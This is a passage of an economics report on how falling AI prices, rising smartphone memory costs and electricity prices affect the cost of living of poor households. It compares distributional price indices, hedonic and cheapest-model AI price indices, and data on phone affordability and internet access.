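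Jaravel and Lashkari applied the method to American prices and spending on 598 items from 1955 to 2019, with a separate basket for each percentile of income. Prices rose by about 875% for the poorest and 700% for the richest. Without the correction, average real consumption per household grew by 270%, or 2.07% a year. The corrected figure, at 2019 prices, is 232%, or 1.89% a year. The difference of 0.18 points a year is larger than the 0.11-point gap over the same period between the Laspeyres and Paasche indices, which has worried economists for far longer.

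Growth is lower after the correction because uncorrected statistics understate Americans' real consumption in 1955 by about 11.5%. Americans were poorer then, so they spent a larger share of their money on necessities, which were cheaper relative to luxuries than in 2019. The size of the correction depends heavily on the base year. At 1984 prices, it lowers growth only from 270% to 267%, because the errors before and after 1984 nearly cancel out.

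When growth is measured at 1984 prices, the usual method understates growth in 2019 by about 10% for Americans at the bottom of the income distribution and 4% for those at the top. These are percentages of the growth rate, so correcting a poor household's growth of 2.0% would raise it to about 2.2%.

New products make the correction bigger. Using barcode data on packaged goods from 2004 to 2014, Jaravel and Lashkari find that the usual method understates growth in 2014 by 2.8% of its measured rate. Adding the estimated value of new products raises this to 8.0%. With official price categories for the same kinds of goods, it is only 0.8%. If AI leads to many new services that mostly better-off people buy, official data could miss much of the correction.

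The method uses today's poorer households as a guide to what households wanted in the past, so it assumes that people at the same living standard have the same tastes in every year. Controlling for age, education, race and region made little difference to the American results. The early data are a weaker point because, before 1984, detailed household spending was available only for 1960 and 1972, and Jaravel and Lashkari had to fill in the years between.

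### An index that needs only one survey

Few countries have a household spending survey for every year. Hochmuth, Pettersson and Weissert (2024), in *A Distributional PCE Price Index From Aggregate Data*, get by with one survey year and the national totals for other years, at the cost of stronger assumptions about tastes. They sort goods into necessities, luxuries and goods whose share does not vary with income. If one leaves out the third kind for simplicity, a household's cost of living changes by

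[(1 − w) P_Lᵋ + w P_Nᵋ]^(1/ε),

where P_L and P_N are price indices for luxuries and necessities, w is the share of its budget that the household spent on necessities in the survey year, and ε is a single number governing how that share falls as people get richer. Rich and poor households differ only in w.

They applied this to US consumption in 71 product groups from 1959 to 2023. Inflation averaged 0.39 percentage points a year more for the tenth of households that consumed least than for the tenth that consumed most, close to the long-run gap that Jaravel and Lashkari found. In 2022 the gap averaged 1.9 points. These figures depend on the choice of data. An earlier paper by Hochmuth and the same colleagues, which used 21 categories of non-durable goods, found no significant long-run gap. Leaving durable goods out of the new index reduced the gap from 0.39 to 0.17 points, and merging the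 product groups into 15 categories reduced it by a similar amount.

Gindelsky and Martin also used the broader American index but found a much smaller gap. They studied a shorter and more recent period, ranked households by income and estimated each group's consumption differently. The data do not show which of these differences matters most.

The model assumes that all households buy luxuries in the same proportions and differ only in how much they spend on them. If AI subscriptions made up 2% of the nation's luxury spending, the model would assign 2% of every household's luxury spending to AI, even for households without a phone. A fall in AI prices would then lower the measured cost of living for people who had bought no AI subscriptions. So the index is useful for measuring broad inflation gaps but unsuitable for deciding whether cheaper AI has reached the poorest.

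### Inferring living standards from what people eat

Both methods need price changes for everything households buy. In poor countries, statisticians can usually price rice or kerosene reliably, but clothing, health care and electronics are much harder because their quality varies so much. *Measuring Welfare and Inequality with Incomplete Price Information* (Atkin, Faber and colleagues, 2020) shows how to estimate the whole cost of living from the part of the basket that has reliable prices.

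An Engel curve relates a household's income to the share of its spending on a particular good. Older studies used the food share to check official inflation. If families spend a smaller share on food than families with the same measured real income used to, they are probably richer than measured. Costa and Hamilton each concluded in 2001 that the US consumer price index had overstated inflation by about 1.6 percentage points a year between the early 1970s and the early 1990s. But their method yields a single correction for everyone, so it cannot show whether inflation differed between rich and poor.

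Atkin and colleagues instead use relative Engel curves, which show how the mix of purchases within a group of goods changes with total spending. Suppose that families who spent 100 rupees per person each month in 1987 used a fifth of their food budget for milk, and that in 2000 the families who used a fifth for milk spent 270 rupees per person. If the relative prices of foods have not changed, the two sets of families should be equally well off, so the cost of that living standard has risen by 170%. Repeating the comparison at other points on the curve gives a separate inflation rate for each level of income, without needing to know how the prices of clothes or doctors' visits changed.

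When relative food prices change, families alter their mix of foods for reasons unrelated to how well off they are. Where food prices are available, Atkin and colleagues estimate this effect and remove it. They also repeat the calculation for many goods and take the median.

One study compared 249 districts in rural India between 1987–88 and 1999–2000, using surveys of about 80,000 households in each round. Reliable prices existed for 132 foods and fuels, which made up about three-quarters of household spending. Before adjusting for inflation, spending per person more than tripled, and it grew fastest among the poor.

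For the poorest tenths of the rural population, the method gives inflation of roughly 160–180% over the period, much the same as an ordinary index of food and fuel prices. This is some reassurance, since food and fuel took more than 80% of the poorest tenth's budget. For richer households the method gives much lower inflation, whereas ordinary indices show slightly lower inflation for the poor than for the rich. Poor rural Indians were therefore catching up with rich ones in real terms if inflation is measured with ordinary indices, as is usual, but not if it is measured from Engel curves.

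The likely reason is that manufactured goods and services became cheaper, better and more varied after India cut its tariffs in the 1990s. The richest tenth of rural households spent about a third of their budgets on things other than food and fuel. AI might produce the same pattern if it mostly improved what better-off people buy, and an index based only on well-measured prices would again miss it.

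*Rags and Riches* (Almås and Kjelsrud, 2017) reached the opposite conclusion, finding that relative price changes in India favoured the poor for most of the period from 1993 to 2012. The two studies cover periods that overlap only partly, so they could both be right. But Almås and Kjelsrud needed a price for every category and, where none existed, used the government's non-food index, which makes little allowance for better quality or new varieties. This would tend to hide gains to the rich. The Engel-curve result avoids this problem but depends on a strong assumption about tastes.

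### The assumption about tastes

The assumption is called quasi-separability. Divide all prices into those inside a group such as food, p_G, and those outside it, p_N. Tastes are quasi-separable if the least cost of living standard u takes the form

e(p, u) = F(g(p_G, u), p_N, u).

This means the prices of non-food goods can affect the mix of foods a family buys only by making the family better or worse off. For example, cheaper clothes may leave a family with enough money to switch from millet to milk. The condition fails if a lower price also makes milk more attractive in some other way, as a cheaper refrigerator might by making milk easier to store.

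Atkin and colleagues tested the assumption in two ways. They tried 108 other ways of grouping the goods, and their estimates changed only modestly. They also estimated the cost of living from food purchases alone and checked whether that estimate responded to fuel prices, which the calculation did not include. If the assumption holds, a 10% rise in fuel prices should raise the estimate by 10% times fuel's share of the budget, and the results were consistent with that.

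The method also works only if tastes have not changed over time in a way that resembles getting richer. If Indian families had come to like milk more, the method would make them look richer than they were. Each living standard must also appear in both surveys, which is a problem for the very poorest when incomes are rising, because the later survey may include nobody that poor.

Jaravel and Lashkari object that the method can avoid estimating how readily people substitute between goods only by ruling out the patterns of price change that matter most, in which the prices of luxuries and necessities diverge. The objection is strongest where no prices are available. In India, adjusting for changes in relative food and fuel prices barely altered the results, and the method does not restrict prices outside those groups.

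A free AI service is a harder test than a cheaper shirt. If a chatbot replaces a paid tutor, the family has money left over and may well buy more milk. If it gives a child help that the family would never have paid for, the child is better off but the food budget is the same, and there is little reason for the family to eat differently. Quasi-separability requires the diet to change in both cases. The method would therefore probably capture AI that saves families money and miss much of the benefit from AI that does not. (Economists have tried to value free services by asking people what they would accept to give them up.)

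### What poor countries could calculate

The first-order rule needs one household survey and a set of price changes. Most countries have both, though the price data often come from towns. The rule is adequate for small changes, and it correctly gives zero for households that buy no AI.

Reservation prices are much harder to estimate. Economists usually estimate price elasticities from scanner data or detailed sales records, which rarely cover the markets and small shops where the poorest buy. An agency could use an elasticity from another country in Hausman's formula, but the result would be little more than an illustration.

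The Jaravel and Lashkari correction needs repeated surveys with comparable lists of goods, and price changes for the full basket. Many poor countries run such surveys every few years but lack good price data for services and manufactured goods. The index by Hochmuth and colleagues needs only one survey, but also a long run of detailed national data on consumption and prices, which is scarce in the same countries.

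The Engel-curve method suits the available data best. It needs two large surveys that itemise food purchases and, ideally, record the quantities bought, so that researchers can work out prices. It also worked despite a change in the Indian questionnaire. The 1999–2000 survey added a question about food eaten in the past week, which led people to report more food spending over the past month and set off a long dispute about how far poverty had fallen. But the extra question did not alter the mix of foods reported, as a 1998 survey that assigned the questions at random confirmed.

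Sample size is the main practical limit, because Atkin and colleagues used only districts with at least 100 households in each round. A smaller country could estimate curves for whole regions instead, if prices are reasonably uniform within each region. Its questionnaire would also need a separate line for AI purchases to show when poor households begin paying for AI, since a single "communication" entry would mix those purchases with phone credit.

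## How fast is AI getting cheaper, and does the fall show in price indices?

Businesses that build on language models usually pay by the token, which is roughly a word fragment. Sellers publish prices per million tokens, so economists have plenty of data. But what a million tokens can accomplish keeps changing, and a price index has to separate changes in price from changes in quality. Estimates of how fast AI has been getting cheaper range from 7% to 97% a year, depending on how researchers separate the two.

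### The same model or the same capability

Statistical agencies often use the matched-model method, which follows the price of the same item from month to month. It works well for rice, because a kilo of rice is much the same every year. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) shows why it works badly for AI, using prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models. Closed models, which only their creators and chosen partners can run, mostly kept their launch price while on sale, and their successors often launched at similar prices. In a typical week, sellers changed the price of 1.8% of closed models, compared with 5.5% of open models, which anyone with suitable computers can download and run.

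Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens. A year later a much better model is released at $10, and the old one still costs $10. A matched-model index shows no change, although $10 now buys far more. The new model has no earlier price, so it joins the index only in its second month, and the index misses the improvement.

The hedonic method adjusts statistically for quality. Researchers estimate how price varies with capability among the models on sale, using an equation such as

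log p = α + βθ + δₜ,

where p is a model's price, θ is its capability, β is the extra (log) price that goes with one more unit of capability, and δₜ is the price level in month t after allowing for capability. Between two months,

change in δ = change in average log price − β × change in average capability.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) applies both methods to prices from January 2025 to July 2026. It measures capability on a scale estimated from scores on 64 benchmarks, which are standard tests of subjects such as mathematics, science and programming. The average log price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year, but their growing capability was worth 0.58 a year, so the hedonic index fell by 0.51, or about 40% a year. The matched-model index fell by 7% a year.

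The 40% estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The first version of the paper gave a faster fall of 0.73 a year in logs (about 52%), but its prices for the last month, August 2026, came from a different source. The index dropped that month even though the median price change was zero among the 203 models with prices in both July and August, so Zhu now ends the index in July.

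The result also depends on which tests go into the scale. Developers may have trained their models on questions from older benchmarks, which would inflate the scores. Zhu flagged six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones and recalculated without them. The ranking of models hardly changed (the correlation was 0.998), but one variant of the index fell by 32% a year instead of 59%. A hedonic index can change even when the ranking barely does, because it depends on how much better one model is than another.

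The fall was also uneven. Half of it came in February and September 2025, when new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index did not fall from January to July 2026.

### The cheapest model that can do the job

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, follow the cheapest option instead of the whole price list. Their index uses Demirer and colleagues' prices and works as follows:

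1. Group models into tiers by benchmark performance.
2. Find the lowest price per token in each tier.
3. Calculate a Fisher index for each pair of neighbouring months, leaving out any tier that did not exist in the earlier month.
4. Multiply the monthly results together.

The index falls by about 97% a year, so tokens that cost $1.00 would cost about 3 cents a year later. But models' answers to benchmark questions also became 2.2 times as long each year, and customers pay for every token. The same job would therefore cost a little over 6 cents, a fall of 94%.

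This approach assumes that models in the same tier are equally good. Demirer and colleagues find that open models are about 90% cheaper than closed models with the same benchmark performance, yet account for less than 30% of the tokens on OpenRouter. Customers presumably value something the benchmarks miss. When an open model replaces a closed one as the cheapest in its tier, the index counts the entire price difference as a fall in price, though some of it may reflect lower quality.

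Other researchers measure the cost of answering whole exam questions, which accounts for answer length directly. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the price per token. Among the most cost-efficient models, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) report a factor of 13 a year, based on the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks.

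| Study | What it prices | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched-model | The same model, per token | January 2025 to July 2026 | 7% |
| Zhu, hedonic | Constant capability, per token | January 2025 to July 2026 | 40% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A given benchmark score, most cost-efficient models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 80–90% |
| Roodman and Bye | A given benchmark score, cheapest way to reach it | Since 2023 | 92% |
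| Korinek and McKelvey | Cheapest model in each tier, adjusted for longer answers | 2023 to 2025 | 94% |

The choice between typical and cheapest prices can't fully explain the gap between 40% and 94%. Zhu also tracked the price of the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability. That price fell by only 37% a year for the level of the median model in January 2025, and by 57% a year for the level that marked off the top quarter of models.

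The age of the capability seems to matter more. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a newly reached performance level falls by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter two years later. Gundlach and colleagues find that on one science benchmark, the cost of the highest scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, and the cost of the lowest by a factor of only 1.7. The median model's capabilities in January 2025 were no longer new, so most of their price fall was probably over.

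Zhu's index also weights obscure and popular models equally. For 56 models with usage data in 2025, a related hedonic index fell by 86% a year unweighted, and by 95% when Zhu weighted models by the tokens people used. The sample is small and comes from a single marketplace, but it suggests that prices may have fallen faster for more popular models.

The 80–94% figure is the better measure of how far the cost of getting last year's best performance has fallen. The 40% figure describes the price list as a whole. We can learn very little about the cost of AI from the matched-model figure, although its method is the closest to the one used for official software prices.

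### Is finished work cheaper?

The cost of using AI to complete a small task, such as answering an exam question correctly, has fallen sharply. According to Roodman and Bye, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science in early 2025 at about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

Zhu tried to build an index of the price per completed task but couldn't determine whether it had risen or fallen. Zhu relied on counts of the tokens each model needed, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had measured only once, in the summer of 2026. The counts covered only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch AI had identified as the cheapest for some level of performance. Because most of those models are missing, this doesn't contradict Epoch AI's result.

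Customers' AI bills may not fall even when the cost of a given task does. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the most capable models on benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because those models were larger and did more reasoning before answering. On OpenRouter, customers paid roughly the same average price per token over time as they moved to better models. A clinic that keeps using AI for the same simple job should pay much less each year, while a software company that always uses the best model may pay more.

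The model's fee is also only part of the cost of most work. If an AI system drafts medical advice for one cent and a nurse spends $2 worth of time checking it, a 94% fall in the price of the draft cuts the total cost by less than 0.5%. The saving becomes large only when the nurse can safely spend less time checking.

Subsidies from investors, which could end, may explain some of the low prices. They are unlikely to explain all of them, because many companies compete to run the same open models and have little room to charge more than their costs. Gundlach and colleagues still find that better algorithms cut costs by a factor of about 3 a year when they use only open models and remove the effect of cheaper hardware.

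### When software prices jumped

The official US price index for computer software and accessories rose by about 20% from November 2025 to March 2026, an annual rate of 73%, according to *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation*, a Federal Reserve note by Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026). Before that, it had been falling by about 5% a year since 2000.

The effect on measured inflation depended on the index. Software and accessories made up 1.2% of the core personal consumption expenditures (PCE) index, which the Federal Reserve prefers, but only 0.035% of the core consumer price index (CPI). Both core indices leave out food and energy. The jump added 0.66 percentage points to core PCE inflation, which was at an annual rate of 4.4%. It would have added less than 0.03 points to core CPI inflation.

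The weights differ by a factor of 34 because the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks households what they spend, while the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which produces the PCE index, starts from what businesses say they sell to consumers. In 2024 the average household reported spending $27.52 on software, $3.48 on apps and games for devices, and $3.75 on portable memory. Households may forget some purchases, and businesses may count software that people bought for work.

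The two categories also differ slightly in what they cover. The CPI category includes flash drives and blank discs, which the PCE category replaces with some data-processing and hosting services. The Bureau of Economic Analysis still uses the CPI category's price index for the PCE category, so the price of flash drives affects the measured price of software.

AI probably raised that price. Data centres use large amounts of flash memory, and their demand has made it scarce, which has also raised the cost of phones. Barbarino and colleagues found that 20 best-selling flash drives cost 69% more on average than in November. They averaged this with the much smaller changes for three kinds of blank disc and estimated that accessories accounted for a tenth to a quarter of the category's rise.

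The note then subtracts the larger estimate to correct the PCE index, lowering the category's inflation from 73% to 52%. This correction looks too large because it removes accessories' contribution but keeps their 30% share of the category, as if their prices had not changed. By the note's own figures, an index of software alone would have risen at an annual rate of 74%. The mismatch matters more if hardly anyone buys blank discs. If all the accessories were flash drives, at the 11% share in the household survey, software would have risen by about 14% over the four months instead of 20%.

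Accounting for quality is harder. The CPI tracks software prices with the matched-model method and makes no explicit adjustment for improvements. This used to work fairly well because shops discounted the old version of a program when a new one came out, and the index recorded the discount. When a seller continuously updates a subscription, there is no old version to discount, so the index has no such price drop to record.

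An AI subscription bought as software or an app would most likely fall into this category. If the seller switches a $20-a-month plan to a much better model and keeps the fee the same, the index shows no change. If customers use the plan twice as much and the seller raises the fee to $25 to cover the computing costs, the index shows 25% inflation, although each use has become cheaper. The same can happen when a company adds AI to an office program and raises the price.

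Barbarino and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini on a range of benchmarks and found an average improvement of 39.4% over the period. If a quarter of that improvement had reached consumer software, annual software inflation would have been 31% instead of 74%. If half had, software prices would have barely risen.

These are scenarios, since nobody knows how much of the improvement reached consumers. A 39% higher test score also doesn't translate into any particular increase in a spreadsheet program's value. Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes that statistical agencies experiment with using benchmark scores to adjust software prices. Zhu's results suggest that an agency could get very different inflation rates from sets of benchmarks that rank the models almost identically.

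Even a perfect adjustment would hardly affect the CPI. If the whole software category became 94% cheaper in a year, core CPI would be lower by

0.035% × 0.94 ≈ 0.03 percentage points.

The same calculation for core PCE gives about 1.1 points. Both figures are far too high for AI alone, because most of the category is ordinary software, games and accessories.

### Free use in the national accounts

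Paid AI subscriptions count as household consumption but free use does not, so most people who use AI don't appear in these weights. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) cites figures from May 2025 of 15.5 million subscribers to ChatGPT's standard paid plan and about 400 million weekly users, so roughly 96% were using it free.

The 2025 System of National Accounts changes how countries record the production of AI more than its use. It lists AI as a distinct type of software, so an agency that follows it can report investment in AI separately. It also treats data as an asset, which agencies value at its production cost, including wages, equipment and a mark-up for commercial producers. Coyle and Poquiz point out that the value of training data depends on how good the resulting models are, which production cost does not measure. These changes can increase measured investment, and so GDP,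 without increasing the recorded consumption of a family that uses a free chatbot.

Measured output can even fall when people become better off. Suppose someone would have paid $100 for help with a tenancy dispute but gets equally good help from a free chatbot. Household spending on legal services falls by $100, and the chatbot adds nothing to measured consumption. If the person spends the $100 on something else, total measured consumption is unchanged, but the accounts still exclude the free advice.

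Price indices can also miss improvements that AI makes to services people pay for. An agency that records the fee for a medical visit will miss a more accurate diagnosis unless it adjusts for quality. Coyle and Poquiz add that AI makes it easier for companies to charge each customer a different price. If an airline sets its fares according to a customer's browsing history, an agency can no longer find out what customers pay for a ticket by looking up the price once.

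Korinek and McKelvey avoid part of the problem by measuring production from the computing power that AI companies use. Answering free users' questions also takes computing power, so the estimate includes free use. It does not show who the users are or what the answers are worth to them.

### What a falling deflator says about output

When the deflator falls rapidly, real output grows much faster than spending. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that American spending on AI computing grew by 142% in 2025, to $219 billion. They assume that about half was spent on running models for users and the rest on research and training. Spending on running models therefore grew 2.42-fold while, by their index, the price fell 16-fold. Multiplying the two gives a 39-fold increase in quality-adjusted output.

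The increase would be only about 4-fold with Zhu's hedonic rate and 2.6-fold with the matched-model rate. This comparison is rough because Zhu's rates cover a slightly different period. All three calculations use the same spending and differ only in how they adjust for quality.

The 39-fold figure is a reasonable measure of how much benchmark-level work AI systems could do, but it does not mean that AI's contribution to people's lives grew 39-fold. Businesses buy much of this output to make other things, and a model that is far better at mathematics may improve a customer-service department only slightly. As an upper bound, Korinek and McKelvey calculate that the quality gains would have added about 4 percentage points to American GDP growth in 2025 if they had passed fully into final goods.

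A deflator for AI output is even less informative about poor consumers, because it reflects what the industry sells. Programming accounts for nearly half of the recent tokens on OpenRouter, whose customers are mostly app developers. In the studies, prices also fell fastest at the highest levels of performance, while customers tend to use much less capable models for translation. A farmer who needs a short, correct answer in a local language may gain little from cheaper answers to PhD-level physics questions, and the benchmarks behind these indices may not show whether answers in that language have improved.

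Applying the deflator to the incomes of people who use only free chatbots, or no AI at all, would credit them with savings they never made.

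## What has AI done to the prices poor households pay, and how many can use it?

Someone with no phone, mobile data or electricity cannot use even a free chatbot. Phones have become more expensive because AI data centres need the same memory chips, and in some places data centres may be raising electricity bills too. For most poor people these prices matter more than the price of tokens, since a family that buys no AI may still be saving up for a phone.

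### Why dearer memory hits cheap phones hardest

A smartphone has two kinds of memory. DRAM holds whatever the phone is working on, and NAND flash keeps apps and photos when the phone is off. Data centres use large amounts of both. The market research firm IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take up about half of available capacity, according to *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026).

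The GSMA, the industry body for mobile operators, cites Counterpoint Research data showing that memory cost more than twice as much in the first quarter of 2026 as two quarters earlier, and that prices rose another 80–90% in the second quarter. Together these increases made memory at least 3.6 times as expensive as nine months earlier. IDC's *Smartphone Market Insights* (2026) reports a similar rise of nearly 300% in a year, to almost four times the earlier price.

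The effect on a phone follows the same arithmetic as a price index, with the phone's parts as the basket:

rise in the cost of parts = memory's share of the cost × rise in the price of memory.

If the price of memory triples, the parts for a phone cost 67% more if memory previously made up a third of their cost, and 20% more if it made up a tenth.

Memory has become a larger share of the cost of making cheap phones. According to figures from the research firm Omdia in Rao (2026), *Thanks, AI companies*, memory made up 59% of the parts cost of phones under $400 in the first quarter of 2026, up from 32% two quarters earlier. For phones under $100 it was 64%. (9to5Google describes the 59% as the upper end for phones between $100 and $400, so the average may be lower.) If the other parts cost the same as before, the rise from 32% to 59% means that the cost of memory tripled and the total parts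 cost rose by about two-thirds.

A manufacturer can respond by raising the price, putting less memory in the phone or dropping the model. Omdia expects makers to cut or freeze memory in their cheaper phones while increasing it in premium ones. If a phone's memory is cut but its price stays the same, a price index doesn't record an increase unless the statistical agency adjusts for quality. Buyers of cheap phones are very sensitive to price, so makers have difficulty passing on the whole cost increase, which gives them a reason to leave that part of the market.

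### Recorded prices and forecasts

Much of the press coverage of phone prices reports forecasts. In IDC's latest forecast, which Gangwar reported on 3 December 2026, the average smartphone price rises 28.7% in 2026 and another 16.5% in 2027, to $682. GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) reports that manufacturers shipped 533 million phones under $200 in 2025 and that IDC expects about 180 million in 2027. Its previous forecast for 2027 was 285 million.

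Omdia forecasts a 22% fall in shipments of phones under $400 in 2026. It also forecasts a fall of nearly 31% for phones under $100, according to Cyprus Mail's *Global smartphone shipments set to decline in 2026 amid rising costs* (2026). IDC has already recorded a 22% drop in global smartphone shipments for the third quarter of 2026, which its *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) attributes to memory costs. Counterpoint recorded a 20% fall, according to Pham's *Global smartphone shipments fall 20% as memory costs push up prices* (2026).

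| | Figure | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory prices, third quarter 2025 to second quarter 2026 | At least 3.6 times as high | Recorded | GSMA |
| All smartphone shipments, third quarter 2026, against a year earlier | Down 20–22% | Recorded | IDC, Pham |
| Average smartphone price, 2026 | Up 28.7% | Forecast | Gangwar |
| Average smartphone price, 2027 | Up 16.5% | Forecast | Gangwar |
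| Shipments of phones under $200, 2025 to 2027 | 533 million to about 180 million | Forecast for 2027 | GeekRadar |
| Shipments of phones under $100, 2026 | Down nearly 31% | Forecast | Cyprus Mail |

The rise in the average price overstates how much more a given phone will cost. As GeekRadar points out, the average goes up when cheap phones disappear from the market, even if no phone changes price. IDC's figures imply an average price of about $455 in 2025, when phones under $200 made up 42% of shipments. If those phones averaged $150, the others averaged about $676. If neither average changed but the cheap phones' share fell to 19%, as IDC expects, the overall average in 2027 would be about $577. By this rough calculation, the changing mix could account for about half of the forecast rise from $455 to $682. Some of that half is still a price increase, because a phone that goes from $190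 to $210 leaves the under-$200 group but is still on sale.

A shopper with $150 to spend is worse off in either case, but an official index would treat the two differently. The matched-model method records the rise from $190 to $210, whereas if the maker discontinues the phone, the index loses an item. Hicks's way of valuing new goods also works in reverse. When a $90 phone vanishes and nothing similar replaces it, its price has in effect risen so high that nobody buys it. Households that would have bought the phone lose their consumer surplus, which the index does not record.

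How long this will last is uncertain. IDC expects relief only in the second half of 2028, because new memory factories will probably serve AI and servers first. It forecasts a 12.6% fall in total shipments in 2027, while Counterpoint forecasts 6%. In June, Omdia forecast a fall of only 0.9%, according to Cyprus Mail's *Global smartphone market shifts towards premium devices* (2026). IDC's August forecast for 2026, in *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026), was worse than its current one, but IDC has since cut its 2027 forecast by 72 million phones.

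The firms agree more about cheap phones. Omdia expects that phones under $100 will still cost too much to make for their prices to fall meaningfully, even if memory gets cheaper in 2027. One hopeful sign is that the research firm TrendForce thinks an older type of memory common in budget phones could start falling in price sooner than expected.

As smartphone shipments fall, many owners will keep an old phone for another year or buy a used one. The people most exposed are those who have never had a smartphone, and many of them live where IDC expects shipments to fall furthest. It forecasts a 20.1% drop in the Middle East and Africa in 2027, compared with 4.5% in Western Europe.

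### What a first phone costs

At the end of 2025, an entry-level phone with internet access cost the poorest fifth of people in low- and middle-income countries 44% of their average monthly income, according to the GSMA's *State of Mobile Internet Connectivity Report 2026*. In sub-Saharan Africa, the figure was 76%. The poorest fifth is a larger group than those below the international poverty line, so the phone probably costs many of the world's poorest an even higher share of their income.

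Phones had been getting more affordable. A year earlier, the GSMA (2025) put the cost of a phone at 48% of monthly income for the poorest fifth across low- and middle-income countries, and the figure for sub-Saharan Africa was 87%, according to Akwagyiram (2025) in *Basic mobile phone costs hold back Africa’s connectivity, report says*. Rising incomes seem to have contributed more to this improvement than prices, at least before 2025. The median price of an entry-level phone in low- and middle-income countries rose from $50 in 2023 to $54 in 2024, according to TelecomLead's *Affordable Smartphones Could Connect 2 bn More People*.

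Most of the rise in memory prices came after these measurements. The GSMA says that entry-level phone prices have since risen sharply but gives no new figure for affordability. IDC expects every major brand to raise prices by 10–30%. If the price of an entry-level phone in sub-Saharan Africa rose by 30% and incomes stayed the same, it would cost the poorest fifth 99% of a month's income instead of 76%. That would more than reverse the previous year's improvement, though prices may change by a different amount for the little-known brands that many poor people buy.

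The GSMA also estimates that a $30 phone could be affordable for almost 1.6 billion more people who live within reach of a mobile network, and a $20 phone for about 2.2 billion, but it now considers both prices unattainable because of the cost of memory. The GSMA has an interest in presenting the problem as serious, because mobile operators earn more when more people own phones and it is lobbying chipmakers for cheaper parts. Its affordability figures are still credible, since they show improvement until the end of 2025.

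### Electricity bills

Memory chips trade on a world market, so an order from a data centre in Virginia can affect the price of a phone in Freetown. Electricity prices, however, are mostly local. Evidence that data centres raise household bills comes largely from the United States and concerns poor households there, not the world's poorest.

New demand for electricity can raise or lower household bills. When power stations are scarce, data centres bid up the price for everyone on the grid, and the utility may have to build new lines and spread the cost over all its customers. But if the grid has spare capacity, a big new customer pays part of the grid's large fixed costs, and everyone else's share falls.

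American studies have linked growing electricity demand both to higher costs and to smaller price rises. The PJM electricity market in the eastern United States holds auctions to pay power stations for being available when needed. Its independent monitor, Monitoring Analytics, compared the results of one auction with and without demand from data centres, and attributed about $9.3 billion of the cost for the year from June 2025 to existing and expected data centres. But Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group found in 2025 that prices had generally risen less in states where electricity demand grew fastest between 2019 and 2024.

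These results conflict less than they seem to. The study of states covers years when many grids still had spare capacity, and it ends before the costly PJM auction took effect. It also measures a correlation, and cheap electricity may have attracted the data centres. The monitor's figure isolates the effect of data centres more directly, but it covers only one part of the bill in one region, and businesses pay some of that amount. Neither result supports a single national figure for how much AI has added to household bills.

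Any increase in electricity prices hurts poor households more, because they spend a larger share of their money on electricity. This is consistent with Jaravel's American figures, in which electricity is one of the few items that account for most of the long-run inflation gap between rich and poor. Who bears the increase also depends on regulators, which can make data centres pay for their own connections or give discounts to low-income customers.

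For the world's poorest, lacking electricity is often a bigger problem than its price. Nearly half of the households in Rwanda's poorest fifth have neither a grid connection nor solar panels. American electricity prices do not affect these households, but they need somewhere to charge a phone.

### Who is offline

According to the GSMA, 4.8 billion people use mobile internet on their own device and 3.4 billion do not. Of those 3.4 billion, 3.1 billion live within reach of a mobile broadband network, a group the GSMA calls the usage gap, and about 300 million have no coverage. Some press reports, including ITWeb's *AI boom threatens smartphone affordability* (2026), mistakenly say that all 3.4 billion have coverage.

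The two groups add up to 8.2 billion, roughly the world's population, so the 3.4 billion include babies and young children. They also include some 700 million people who go online on someone else's phone. That helps explain why the United Nations figure for people not connected to the internet at all in 2025, cited in The Star's *GSMA* (2026), is much lower, at 2.2 billion. The UN figure is better for estimating how many people have no access to a chatbot, while the GSMA's shows how many lack convenient and private access.

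The usage gap, the share of people who have mobile internet coverage but don't use it, can widen even as more people get online. In Africa, the gap grew by nearly 20 percentage points between 2015 and 2024, to 64%, while the share of people without coverage fell from 41% to 9%, according to TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens*. The gap widened because networks spread faster than phones did. If both figures are shares of the whole population, the share of Africans using mobile internet rose from roughly 15% to about 27%.

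However, growth in mobile internet use has slowed. About 160 million people worldwide started using it in 2025, down from 190 million the year before. Memory prices can explain little of this slowdown, because they began rising sharply only late in the year.

In the GSMA's surveys of low- and middle-income countries, the price of a phone is the biggest barrier to getting online, followed by a lack of digital skills. Among people already online in five African countries, 77% said in a 2022 survey that something limited their use, and 66% of those, or about half of all users, named the cost of data. Cheaper phones would therefore bring more people online, but the cost of data could still limit how much they use the internet. Cheaper phones would also do little for people who cannot read.

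### Who uses AI

Figures on AI use by country income are less precise than those on phones. A 2024 study by Liu and Wang found that low-income and lower-middle-income countries accounted for about 25% of web traffic to AI chatbots and about 15% of traffic to search engines. These countries have roughly half the world's population, so their chatbot traffic per person was about a third of the level in richer countries, and their search traffic per person was less than a fifth.

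So poorer countries were further behind in web search than in AI, which is unusual for such a new technology. This does not show that poor people in those countries were using chatbots. Much of the traffic from lower-middle-income countries could come from city dwellers in India. Visit counts also do not show how many people made the visits, and they would miss people who reach a chatbot through a messaging app. The figures are two years old, which is a long time for a technology that has spread this quickly.

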